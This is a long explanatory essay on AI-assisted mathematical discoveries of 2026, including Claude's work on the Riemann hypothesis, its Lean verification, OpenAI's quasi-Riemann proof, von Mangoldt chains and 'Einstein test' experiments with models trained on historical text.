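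Anthropic's *How the two-thirds argument was found*, which Claude compiled from the logs without human editing, sorts the 60 sub-agents by what they turned out to be for:

| Purpose | Sub-agents |
|---|---|
| Developing the core ideas | 2 |
| Attempts on the hypothesis that failed or went unused | 30 |
| Work useful to the paper but outside the proof | 6 |
| Other results and tools | 7 |
| Checking arguments | 13 |
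| Writing the paper | 1 |
| Searching the literature | 1 |

Anthropic's announcement says that 13 other agents contributed ideas to the two that mattered. That number seems to combine the groups of six and seven, but the longer account shows several of these agents working on other things.

The coordinator started 13 approaches in half an hour, then five more a few hours later. Two never ran because Sumner interrupted them, and the others all failed. The coordinator told most sub-agents to test their ideas on a control case, a function much like zeta for which mathematicians know that Riemann's statement is false. If an argument also "proves" the statement for the control, it must contain an error.

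One sub-agent tried to construct an object that would have made the hypothesis true automatically, but found that a quantity that should always have been positive was often negative. The coordinator did nothing with this for twelve hours. When Sumner asked for more ideas, the coordinator suggested that the negative values might count the zeros off the line, and told a new sub-agent to find an upper limit on them.

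### One half, then two thirds

The new sub-agent, E2, worked with a matrix, a square table of numbers, that a computer can calculate from the primes alone. A matrix of this kind has real numbers called eigenvalues associated with it. E2 found no negative eigenvalues in the range it could compute, so the plan it had been given was useless. It then counted the positive ones.

Zeros off the line come in mirror-image pairs. Suppose a stretch of the plane contains N zeros, with K distinct ones on the line. Each of those K zeros, and each pair off the line, can produce at most one positive eigenvalue. The number of positive eigenvalues, P, is therefore at most K + (N − K)/2, so K is at least 2P − N. A calculation from the primes shows that P is at least about three quarters of N, so K is at least about half of N.

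Sumner then wrote "Push it to 2/3". The coordinator gave this job to a second sub-agent and wrongly predicted which approach would work. After three hours, that sub-agent wrote down a new inequality with a five-line proof. Four minutes later, an infrastructure fault stopped it mid-sentence. The coordinator read the files it had left, recognised their importance and restarted the sub-agent.

The inequality is easiest to understand when the zeros are far enough apart not to affect each other. Each eigenvalue μ gets a score of 2μ − μ². A single zero on the line has μ = 1 and scores 1, while several zeros at the same point score less. A pair off the line has one eigenvalue a and another −b, with a − b = 2. Its total score is 4 − a² − b², which cannot be above zero because a is at least 2. The scores therefore add up to at most K. Calculations with the primes give a sum of about N for the eigenvalues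 and about 4N/3 for their squares, so K is at least about 2N − 4N/3, or two thirds of N. The sub-agent's inequality shows that this still holds when the zeros do affect each other. Another sub-agent had found a better choice of matrix, which lowers 4/3 to 1.3275 and raises the result to just over 67.2%.

Claude's result used mostly existing ideas, combining recent work by Baluyot, Goldston, Suriajaya and Turnage-Butterbaugh with a 2000 paper by Enrico Bombieri. But James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, told Scientific American (*No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*) that the problem was "in need of a new real idea" and that Claude's result seemed to provide one. He saw no way to get from this method to the Riemann hypothesis.

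### How much did encouragement do?

Anthropic says that Sumner mostly sent messages such as "keep going" and "believe in yourself", which helped Claude get past its doubts about making progress. Judging by the logs, Sumner's role was somewhat larger. Sumner suggested the starting points for three early ideas, all of which failed, asked for new directions just before the one that led to the result, and set the target of two thirds. Claude described the human's part as "thin in content and decisive in direction". The coordinator had guessed the new target three minutes before Sumner named it but had not started work on it.

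Sumner chose the Riemann hypothesis as the problem, and the coordinator decided to ask what share of the zeros lies on the critical line. Both core ideas came from sub-agents that departed from their instructions. The decision to stop was shared. The coordinator judged that the method could not reach 100%, and when the paper was ready it wrote that "the next reader should be a person". The mathematicians Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, both at Anthropic, then studied the argument, and Claude worked with another employee to turn it into a Lean proof.

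### How Alpöge and Claude reached the Riemann hypothesis

As a student, Alpöge planned to tackle the Riemann hypothesis decades later, and in the meantime he tried to learn every tool it might need. On 20 November 2026 he published a proof he had found with Claude, along with a four-page note on how it came about. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) dates the work from 6 October to 16 November.

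Alpöge started from a method that Sergei Stepanov had used for the related problem of counting an equation's solutions in a finite number system. The method is to build a polynomial that is zero several times over at every solution, as (x − 1)³ is zero three times at x = 1. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if it is zero ten times at every solution, there can be at most 100 solutions. The number of repeats is called the multiplicity, and for a given degree, raising it lowers the limit.

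Nobody had a good equivalent of multiplicity for prime numbers. Alpöge compares finding one to differentiating whole numbers. He had worked out how to combine two ideas in a simplified setting and steered Claude towards a similar situation in the full problem. Claude then suggested imitating multiplicity with a long chain of theta lifts. A theta lift turns one highly symmetric function, called an automorphic form, into another with a different kind of symmetry. For a sum over the primes up to X, Claude proposed a chain of about √X lifts, or about a thousand for the primes up to a million. Alpöge says he has little mastery of the automorphic forms involved and that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

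*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) gives the overall plan. The theta lifts and other tools show that certain sums over primes never rise much above the square root of x, for every x in a series of intervals that lie further and further out. A zero to the right of the critical line would eventually push one of these sums above that limit, so there are no zeros there. A symmetry of the zeta function across the line rules out zeros on the left as well.

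Alpöge chose the problem and the starting point, and he and Claude each chose part of the method. The work would be finished when they had a complete proof that Lean accepted. Alpöge decided to publish the proof before he understood all of it, and to do so without a written paper because the prose version he drafted with Claude ran past 250,000 pages. This account of who did what relies mainly on his recollection and a timeline that Claude compiled for him. His description of Claude's contribution is believable because he had little reason to understate his own part in solving the problem he most wanted to solve.

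*Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI, says that this result, unlike other recent ones, seems to have needed the expertise of the person guiding the AI. Experts could not make sense of the outline in Alpöge's note, and one told the magazine that the Lean proof was the only reason to take it seriously.

### Checking 17 million lines

The archive contains 175,187 files and about 819,000 theorems and lemmas. Volunteers who work on Lean and on Mathlib, its library of established mathematics, checked it within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) goes through four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard set out eight days before the announcement.

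Alpöge used the definition of the Riemann hypothesis already in Mathlib, which experts had checked against what mathematicians mean by it. Dozens of people compiled the code successfully. Two independent programs checked whether the code proves that statement or a subtly altered one, and found no difference. Lean relies on a small program called a kernel to check each logical step. Because a bug in Lean could let a false proof through, volunteers also ran other kernels, written by different people in different programming languages. Two of these come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof. All of them accepted Alpöge's proof.

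Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at Waterloo, ran a separate check. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, and that a second kernel checked all 1,484,729 definitions and results they rely on. The archive also contains a proof of the hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that govern primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13, ...

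Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. Six kernels accepted it in five hours.

Understanding the proof is taking longer. Three days after the announcement, Maier wrote that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain it from beginning to end. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems, but it still relies on the Lean code for thirteen steps that it doesn't prove. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao ranks three results that appeared on the same day by how well people have "digested" them, and puts this one last. It is therefore still partly unclear whether the proof contains new concepts.

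### What exact checking makes possible

A system that fails hundreds of times before it succeeds needs a way to recognise success. Suppose that one attempt in a thousand produces a correct proof, and that the checker wrongly accepts 1% of the incorrect ones. Out of 100,000 attempts, it will accept 100 correct proofs and about 1,000 wrong ones, and people will have to read them all to find the correct ones. If the checker accepts no wrong proofs, only the 100 correct ones remain. More attempts then produce more correct proofs, and the wrong attempts use computing time but nobody has to read them.

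Claude's own referees in the August search were unreliable. One was at least 99% sure of the key inequality but put the chance that the whole theorem was right at about 40%. The referees still caught a real gap and proposed the repair, and the control cases eliminated many bad ideas with little effort. The exact check came at the end. OpenAI's model also produced its counterexample before anyone verified it, and a short proof and a few experts were enough to confirm it. Alpöge's proof depended much more heavily on Lean because no group of referees would have read 250,000 pages.

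Easy checking also changes which problems get attention. Litt points out that a mathematician picks a few questions and tries to understand them deeply, while the best autonomous AI results have come from running models through whole lists of problems. OpenAI released 377 results in October, most of them from a single prompt, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, which Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) calls an incredible accomplishment. Also in 2026, Claude disproved the Jacobian conjecture in algebra, and AI proved a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis in October.

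Lean checks only the formal proof, so a theorem can be correct even if the written explanation of it is wrong. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not match the written one. Alpöge's proof avoids this problem because it came without a written version.

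## Did the AI proofs of 2026 need new concepts?

A computer can check that a proof is correct, but a person has to read it to find out whether its ideas are new. Number theorists have done this for OpenAI's proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, released in October 2026, about six weeks before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis itself. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), mathematicians had long expected such a proof to require new concepts, but it did not.

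Under the Riemann hypothesis, all nontrivial zeros of the zeta function have real part 1/2. Mathematicians had long known that the real parts of these zeros are all below 1, but they could not rule out real parts arbitrarily close to 1. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is that no real part exceeds some fixed number below 1. As Ji (2026) explains in *Proof of Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using Q(i)*, OpenAI's two papers prove this with bounds of 11/12 and 7/8.

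The limit controls how far the number of primes can stray from the standard estimate. There are about 10³⁸ primes below 10⁴⁰. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a limit of 7/8 means that the estimate is off by at most about 10³⁵, whereas the full hypothesis would reduce this to about 10²⁰. The weaker result is still a large advance, because nobody had proved a bound of this kind with any exponent below 1. Maksym Radziwiłł, a number theorist at New York University, told Quanta Magazine that most consequences of the Riemann hypothesis already follow from it.

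### How the old tools fitted together

Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, used AI models to read 38 of the 372 families of results in OpenAI's October release and to pick out the ideas in each. Stripped of detail, the argument for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis goes like this:

1. The Möbius function μ(n) is 0 if the square of a prime divides n. Otherwise it is +1 if n has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. When we add up μ(n) for all n up to some limit, most of the +1s and −1s cancel. An old argument of John Littlewood's turns good enough cancellation into a region without zeros.
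2. The proof bounds a whole family of sums instead of this one. For each number u, it multiplies every term by a symbol that depends on whether u is a perfect sixth power in arithmetic modulo n. If u really is a sixth power, such as 2⁶, the symbol is 1 for almost every n, and the new sum is nearly a copy of the original. If the original were large, its copies would be large too, so it is enough to show that the sums in the family are small on average.
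3. A standard technique called Poisson summation replaces the symbols with sextic Gauss sums, which add up points on a circle with those symbols as weights. A known identity then merges μ(n) with the sextic Gauss sum into a cubic one, and the unpredictable signs disappear.
4. Cubic Gauss sums are the coefficients of the cubic theta function, a highly symmetric function that Kubota and Patterson studied in the 1970s. Its symmetry turns the family based on sixth powers into a family based on squares.
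5. For squares, mathematicians already had a strong enough inequality for the average size of such sums. For sixth powers they did not.

Every tool in OpenAI's proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis existed beforehand, including work on cubic Gauss sums by Radziwiłł and Alexander Dunn, a number theorist at Georgia Tech. They had taken up a problem on which Roger Heath-Brown had made the last big advance two decades earlier (Quanta Magazine, 2022). "Seeing our tools used in OpenAI's proof was unexpected," Dunn says in Georgia Tech's *Dunn's Research Contributes to OpenAI's Proof of the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis*. He told Quanta Magazine that the proof is "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

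Experts had some reason to think that existing tools would not be enough. The proof needs a bound that, on average over the family, is about as strong as the generalised Riemann hypothesis. The obvious tool for such families, the general inequality for cubic symbols, cannot be improved. The model got around this obstacle by switching from sixth powers to squares. Xie found no earlier use of the cubic theta function's symmetry to bound sums of μ, and classes the overall design as a combination "leaning new".

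This seems to be recombination, and it was very productive. Ji has since replaced the cubic Gauss sums with quartic ones, which gives a shorter proof in a different number system but a weaker limit of 599/600. Thorner's *A quasi-Riemann hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions* (2026) proves a limit of 1 − 1/6000 for the zeta function of every number field, following the strategy of recent work on Artin's conjecture about primitive roots. An AI system, AxiomProver, generated that proof and verified it in Lean. The hardest part was formalising Kazhdan and Patterson's older theory of functions like the cubic theta function.

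### An Erdős problem and a random walk

The case for a new concept is stronger in a much shorter AI proof. Erdős called a set of whole numbers primitive if no member divides another. The set {6, 10, 15} is primitive, and so is the set of all primes. The score of a set is the sum of 1/(a ln a) over its members a. For {6, 10, 15} this is 0.093 + 0.043 + 0.025, or about 0.16. The primes score about 1.64, and Jared Lichtman proved in his doctoral work that no primitive set scores higher.

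In 1966 Erdős, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi conjectured that if all the members of a primitive set are large, the score cannot be much more than 1. Lichtman had lowered the limit to about 1.399. In April 2026 Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced mathematical training, gave the problem to the language model GPT-5.4 Pro in a single prompt and received a proof. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* reports that Price did not know the problem's history and passed the answer to Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, who saw that it was special.

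The proof rests on a formula that number theorists have known for a long time. The von Mangoldt function Λ(q) equals log p if q is a power of the prime p, and 0 otherwise. The sum of Λ(q) over all the divisors q of a number n is log n. For 12, the divisors 2 and 4 each contribute log 2, and 3 contributes log 3, which makes log 12. Dividing each term by log n gives numbers that add up to 1, so we can treat them as probabilities. From 12, a random walk divides by 2 with probability 0.28, by 4 with probability 0.28 and by 3 with probability 0.44. It repeats this process from each new number until it reaches 1.

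*Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) describes one version of the argument as a flow. Suppose an amount 1/(n log n) of water leaves each number n and splits according to these probabilities. The amount that arrives at n from its multiples is almost the same. The total crossing from numbers of at least x to numbers below x is 1, plus an error that shrinks like 1/log x. Each drop moves only from a number to one of its divisors, so no drop can pass through two members of a primitive set. If all the members are at least x, the amounts flowing through them cannot add up to more than the total crossing. Those amounts are the terms of the score, so the score is at most about 1.

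Earlier work had in effect used a different walk, one that always divides by the largest prime factor. From 12, it can only go to 4, then 2, then 1. This walk also works for a looser kind of set, for which the conjecture is false by a factor of about 1.78, and Alexeev and colleagues say this helps explain why abandoning it helped. Terence Tao, a coauthor, told Scientific American that everyone who had tried the problem began with the same standard moves and "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one".

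### Who made the concept?

Lichtman says the model's raw proof was "actually quite poor" and that an expert had to work out what it meant. Lichtman and Tao shortened the proof. Tao called the outcome "a new way to think about large numbers and their anatomy", though he added that its long-term significance was still unclear.

Alexeev and colleagues are unusually precise about who did what. GPT-5.4 Pro generated the first proof of the 1966 conjecture without help, and a similar run proved a second conjecture from the same year. The model also assisted with Lichtman's theorem about the primes, but people contributed the downward version of the walk and two of the lemmas that made it work. They also wrote the general definition, named the "von Mangoldt chain", and wrote the final proofs of all the results.

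Parts of the idea go back further, to 1966, when David Lubell gave a short proof of a theorem about collections of sets in which none contains another. Alexeev and colleagues regard their arguments as generalisations of his. They also point out that, by a theorem of Richard Stanley, a limit on such scores holds for every primitive set exactly when some suitable random chain exists. So if the conjecture was true, a proof along these lines had to exist, but nobody had noticed that such a simple chain would work.

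A useful primitive should shorten old solutions and make new ones reachable, and the von Mangoldt chain does well on both counts. It gives a shorter proof of Lichtman's theorem, and it settled two conjectures open since 1966 as well as a corrected form of a third. It also covers enough cases to count as a concept. The model found the connection and used it once, in a proof that was hard to read. People then isolated it, defined it and recognized how widely it applied, much as researchers had to do with AlphaZero's chess ideas.

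The company Arb Research used GPT-5.4 to generate several more proofs for the same problem, and Alexeev and colleagues found a second idea implicit in them. They call it the "zeta process", a random whole number that changes in continuous time, always to one of its own divisors. They made the idea explicit and showed that it explains one of the formulas in their paper.

### The ideas inside the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

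Nobody has yet done the same for the proof that Levent Alpöge found with Claude. Tao's first impression was that it uses the full power of modern work on arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, a network of links between number theory and highly symmetric functions. According to Torres, the number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta Magazine that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. These remarks suggest that the proof combines existing ideas, as the quasi-Riemann proof does, but on a far larger scale.

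The announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis may contain a new concept. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* locates the difficulty in a single estimate about primes, so any new idea is probably there. The obvious candidate is the long chain of theta lifts that Claude proposed as a stand-in for multiplicity. If the chain fills that role in general, it is much more than a trick for one proof. The number theorists Hector Pasten and Carlo Pagano have discussed with Scientific American what the proof's new ideas might make possible.

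For now this is a guess about an argument that few people can follow. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician whose four questions guided the Lean check, as saying "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Hundreds of mathematicians crowded in to hear Jack Thorne, a number theorist at Cambridge, lecture on the proof on 1 December (Plus Maths, *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*).

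In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) welcomed the result and wrote, "Now the work on RH can begin." Brian Conrad, another number theorist, had called it outrageous to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. Persiflage replies that this attitude belongs to a time when a proof could exist only if its author understood it, which is no longer the case. Persiflage also borrows Daniel Litt's image of a library containing every possible book, from which Alpöge took one that held a proof, but later regretted the wording because it suggests that Alpöge did very little. The image is also a poor fit for the question of whether the proof needed new concepts, because such a library would already contain every concept.

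In a lecture that summer, before the proof existed, Tao argued that mathematicians should care less about being first to prove a result and more about what he calls canonicalization, giving the result "its right proof rather than its first proof". New concepts often appear at that stage. The von Mangoldt chain took its definite form when people rewrote a poor proof, and the same may happen to the theta lifts.

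### Bessis and the value of definitions

The mathematician David Bessis would say that all this attention to theorems misses the hardest part of mathematics. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) draws on his own work in Garside theory, a small branch of algebra. He ranks Theorem 0.5 of an old preprint as his second-best result, though he calls it "shockingly easy to prove". The proof takes a few pages once the preliminaries are in place, and those are easier still, because they mostly repeat a dozen or so classical papers with one set of axioms replaced by a slightly more general one. Stating the theorem was also straightforward. He writes that the hard part was sensing that there should be "something like Theorem 0.5" and finding a framework in which it was easy to express.

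That framework consists mainly of two definitions, numbered 2.4 and 9.3. Other mathematicians took them up, and they appear in a 700-page book on Garside theory. Bessis also used Definition 9.3 as the "magic ingredient" in his proof of a well-known conjecture, the K(π,1) conjecture for finite complex reflection groups. Proving it made his reputation. He calls the self who proved it a "social parasite" of the self who wrote the definitions, whom he considers a much better mathematician. He complains that mathematicians award "zero points" for definitions and give the best jobs to people who prove the hardest theorems.

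If Bessis is right, a machine could prove one famous theorem after another without doing the part of mathematics that matters most. He published this view in April 2026, before the summer and autumn proofs. None of them refutes it, because proving a hard theorem from existing definitions doesn't show that a machine can make new ones.

This is only one example, and Bessis chose it because the proof depended almost entirely on the definitions. He says research isn't always like that. The example also shows how closely definitions and theorems depend on each other. Without the K(π,1) conjecture, he would have had a much weaker case that Definition 9.3 was a good one.

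Starting from a similar premise, Grant Sanderson, who makes mathematical videos, proposes in *If math is more than proof* (2026) that universities give credit for what he calls a "motivated explanation", much as they have done for new proofs. That would reward the people who turned GPT-5.4 Pro's output into von Mangoldt chains, though it would not settle how much credit the model should get.

### The case for recombination

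The other side can reply that most human mathematics isn't theory-building either. Dunn and Radziwiłł's tools extended Heath-Brown's, and all three mathematicians depended on the theta function of Kubota and Patterson. In Boden's terms, this work is exploration. If a human had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis with the same synthesis, colleagues would hardly have complained that the proof contained no new definitions.

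The list of solved problems is also weak evidence about whether AI can create concepts, because problems that existing concepts can solve tend to be solved first. The first solutions were therefore likely to look like recombination, whoever or whatever produced them. The problems that need a new theory are the ones still open. The solutions do show that existing concepts were enough for more problems than experts thought. Experts sometimes said a problem needed new ideas when it needed more old ideas than one person can hold in mind.

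Concepts may also matter less to a machine than to a person, since a system that can carry an argument through 250,000 pages has less need of a definition that would shorten the argument to 50. An AI proof without new concepts may therefore reflect the system's capacity for long searches and arguments more than an inability to invent concepts. Human readers still need the short version, and even a very strong system would eventually meet problems too large to solve without new definitions.

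No one asked these systems for a theory, either. A proof or a counterexample counted as success, so a model with a promising definition did not need to develop it further.

### Has anyone adopted an AI system's definition?

Xie's survey of OpenAI's release is the most systematic search so far for new ideas in AI proofs. It classifies eleven of the 38 families simply as "new" and nine simply as "combination", with mixed verdicts for nearly all the others. "New" means that Xie found no precedent for an object, inequality or way of organising a proof, "even though its parts are classical". By that standard, a well-chosen recombination can count as new, as the von Mangoldt chain does. Xie found no new foundational theory comparable to motives or perfectoid spaces, two frameworks that reorganised large parts of geometry and number theory.

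The verdicts are provisional. An AI model read each family only once and usually picked out at most three ideas, so it could easily have missed a theory spread over many papers. The literature searches were incomplete, and Xie chose the families because their problems were famous.

The proofs in the survey often use an established theorem in an unexpected place. For example, to show that an infinite group called Thompson's group F lacks a certain averaging property, OpenAI's model used a 1983 theorem about maps that move every point by at least some fixed distance. Other proofs use an existing idea without citing its source. One proof, about charged particles moving near the speed of light, relies on an idea close to one in a 2025 paper by Cheverry and Ibrahim. The published summary of the model's reasoning cites that paper six times, but the proof never cites it.

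Sophie Huiberts, who works on optimisation, writes in *This is normal bad work* (2026) that anyone who proves a theorem must at least explain which steps required new ideas and which are already well known, and that OpenAI has not done so. Without that information, outsiders have to work out what the model already knew before they can tell whether it invented anything.

People have begun to reuse ideas from AI proofs. Xie used a lemma from OpenAI's work on circuits, the networks of simple logical operations that computers are built from, to extend a result about three-layer circuits to circuits with any fixed number of layers. This is promising, although Xie is also the person who catalogued the lemma.

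The von Mangoldt chain has led to further results. Przemek Chojecki, again with GPT-5.4, used similar methods to answer another of Erdős's questions. Will Sawin and Ofir Gorodetsky noticed that versions of the results hold for polynomials and for permutations. All this happened within weeks, largely on the website where Price had posted the proof. The method does not seem to work on a version of the problem for real numbers, because divisibility no longer provides steps for the walk.

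The closest thing to a definition that others have adopted came out of a language model's proof, but people wrote the definition. It is also very recent. By comparison, Bessis posted his preprint in 2006, and the proof that made Definition 9.3 famous in his field did not appear until 2015.

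## Could an AI that knows only older science arrive at a later theory?

It may take years to find out whether the von Mangoldt chain, or anything else from the AI proofs of 2026, was a concept worth having. Physicists already know the value of older discoveries such as general relativity, so a tester could take an AI system that has never encountered that theory, give it the physics Einstein had, and see whether it arrives at the theory. Researchers call this the Einstein test.

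### How the test would work

In the most detailed proposal, the developers first submit the system's design and training method to a testing team. A committee of experts picks a historical breakthrough and compiles everything people knew before it and nothing they learned afterwards. The system trains on this collection and can consult it later. The testers then describe the problems that troubled scientists at the time. The system may ask for experiments, and experts supply the results of any that people could have done then. The run ends when the system announces a solution or gives up. The system passes if its theory is formally equivalent to the historical one, or better.

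Whether an AI can arrive at a known later theory is a firmer standard than a panel's opinion of what is new. The test is hard mainly to prepare, because one leaked sentence could give the theory away, and so could the wording of the task. For special relativity, the proposal suggests asking the system to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks. But nobody had observed this in 1905. Physicists learned to expect it from the theory, so the question gives away much of the answer.

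Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a simpler version at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, according to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article summarising a Nature feature. Developers would train a language model on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it arrives at general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity.

Hassabis's version, with its 1911 cutoff, leaves out the step that people usually have in mind when they talk about Einstein's leap. That step was the equivalence principle, his starting point for general relativity. Someone in a freely falling lift floats, as if gravity had disappeared, and someone in a lift that accelerates through empty space feels the floor pushing upwards, as if the lift were standing on the earth. If no experiment inside the lift can distinguish the two situations, gravity must bend light, because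 a light beam crossing the accelerating lift follows a curved path relative to its walls. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, dates this idea to 1907, when Einstein was finishing a review article on relativity. The article contains it, so a complete library of 1911 would too. Einstein still had to find the right mathematics and the final equations, which was very hard and took him until November 1915.

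### Models that have read only old text

A current model told to pretend that it is 1911 may still use later knowledge. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) reports that such instructions do not reliably remove that knowledge, especially when the question is only indirectly linked to the later event. Researchers therefore train models from scratch on old text.

Michael Hla, an independent AI researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900, hoping it would produce quantum mechanics and both theories of relativity. He gave it Einstein's thought experiment with the lift and descriptions of observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. On the photoelectric effect, the model once answered that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's 1905 idea that light delivers its energy in separate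 packets. Hla reports that nothing came of this and that the model failed most of the time. It could write plausible-sounding physics, but it was usually imitating phrases from its sources without grasping how the phenomena were connected.

Even the good answer falls well short of Einstein's because it lacks his rule that the energy of a packet of light is proportional to the light's frequency. That rule explains why faint violet light can release electrons from some metals when bright red light can't. Isaac Newton had also argued that light consists of particles, so older books contain plenty of statements like the reported answer.

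Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a larger model, Talkie-1930, with 13 billion parameters. They trained it on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases. The project's own model page, talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, gives the same figure. They suggest testing whether such a model could arrive at later inventions, including Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers and the 1942 patent for xerography, but they report no attempt yet.

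Levine and colleagues began with two simpler measurements. The first was surprise, meaning how improbable the model finds the description of an event. For nearly 5,000 events from a New York Times feature, Talkie's surprise rose after 1930, most clearly for the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. The second tested whether a model that knows nothing of digital computers can learn to program. Each model saw a few example functions in Python and had 100 tries at every new problem. Models of the same design that had learned from the web, which contains code, did far better than the historical models. The historical models improved slowly with size, but all their correct answers were one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In the case the researchers show, the model saw a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and it wrote the decoding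 function by changing a plus to a minus. This is a real but small generalisation, which they take as a sign that the model understands inverse operations.

### How later knowledge gets in

Old books can contain newer material, such as an editor's introduction or a footnote, and archives sometimes record the wrong date. An earlier version of Talkie, with 7 billion parameters, had learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal. The larger version has also learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Transcription can introduce modern facts too. The most accurate current software for reading scanned pages is an AI model that sometimes inserts them, so the team relied on older software that makes more mistakes.

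Teaching the model to hold a conversation brings in further modern influences. Levine and colleagues used one of Anthropic's Claude models to grade Talkie's answers, and after this training the smaller version wrote in numbered lists like those in web articles. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, were stricter with their own model, TypewriterLM. They trained it only on answers whose words appear in a source passage from before 1914, apart from a short list of words like "the" and "this". They also removed library stamps and web addresses, but say that removing every trace of later knowledge is still hard.

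Leakage of later science into the training text can help a model pass a test it would otherwise fail, but it is unlikely to make a model fail. The failures so far are therefore still valid evidence, but anyone who claims a success will have to show that the training text contained nothing about the answer.

### Small models and thin data

Hla's model, with 3.29 billion parameters, is far weaker than the systems that produced the proofs of 2026. Luo and colleagues tested it, under the name GPT-1900, alongside other historical models and two modern ones. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two sets of school science questions and on a test of choosing how an everyday scene continues. Almost every question has four options, so a model that guessed would get about 25% right.

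| Model | Parameters | Text | Science, easier | Science, harder | Everyday scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 3.29 billion | Up to 1900 | 36.7 | 23.9 | 32.3 |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 1700–1913 | 43.3 | 27.9 | 36.1 |
| Talkie-1930 | 13 billion | Up to 1930 | 55.8 | 35.6 | 49.8 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.55 billion | Up to 2019 | 50.8 | 28.2 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | Up to 2025 | 77.4 | 51.6 | 65.9 |

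GPT-1900 does no better than guessing on the harder school questions, though some of them probably cover things that nobody knew in 1900. A model this weak was never going to discover quantum mechanics, so its failure to do so is almost no evidence about larger models.

Talkie's size explains only part of its weakness, since Qwen3-4B beats it with less than a third of the parameters. Levine and colleagues trained a modern twin of Talkie, with the same design and amount of computation, on text from the web. The twin scored higher on average, and removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. Bad transcription probably accounts for some of the rest. In their experiments, a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned only 30% as much from a given amount of computation as one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. A simple clean-up raised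 this to 70%.

The models' training texts also differ from what Einstein read. Of TypewriterLM's 54 billion tokens, 97.7% come from books in Harvard's library and 0.13% from a collection of Royal Society papers. Both TypewriterLM and Talkie learned almost entirely from English text, but Planck and Einstein published in German, and much of the geometry behind general relativity appeared in German, French or Italian.

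These are good excuses, and it isn't clear that anyone can remove them. Levine and colleagues think they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. They had hoped to release an intermediate model in the summer of 2026, but in September *Time Machine Experiments* still listed the 13-billion version among the largest. If the original ChatGPT is the limit, there may be too little old text to train a strong reasoner, and no model would be suitable for Hassabis's test. Neither team gave its historical model extra practice on algebra and geometry problems that a program generates and checks, which would teach it to reason without teaching it any later physics.

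### Physics in invented worlds

The other way round the problem is to keep a strong model and change the physics. Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, invented worlds whose laws appear in no textbook, or only in very old ones, and described what happens there in everyday language. The test has four stages:

1. The model reads 10 to 12 observations and works out rules that explain them.
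2. It rewrites the rules so that somebody else could apply them, with definitions and limits.
3. It uses them to make numerical predictions about new situations.
4. It reviews its own work and says which step, if any, contains an error.

Each stage is a fresh session that receives only the model's earlier output. Two language models judge the results, and a person settles any round where the judges differ too much. A run passes if the first three stages are all correct. Two of the worlds also have a separate check on the theory's structure.

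Zhang tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in three worlds whose physical laws differ from ours. In the first, force equals mass times velocity instead of mass times acceleration, so a cart moves at a steady speed while somebody pushes it and stops when they stop. The second follows Aristotle's mechanics. The third, Decay World, has unfamiliar laws in four areas of physics at once. The models passed 6 of 15 runs in each of the first two worlds and none of 15 in the third.

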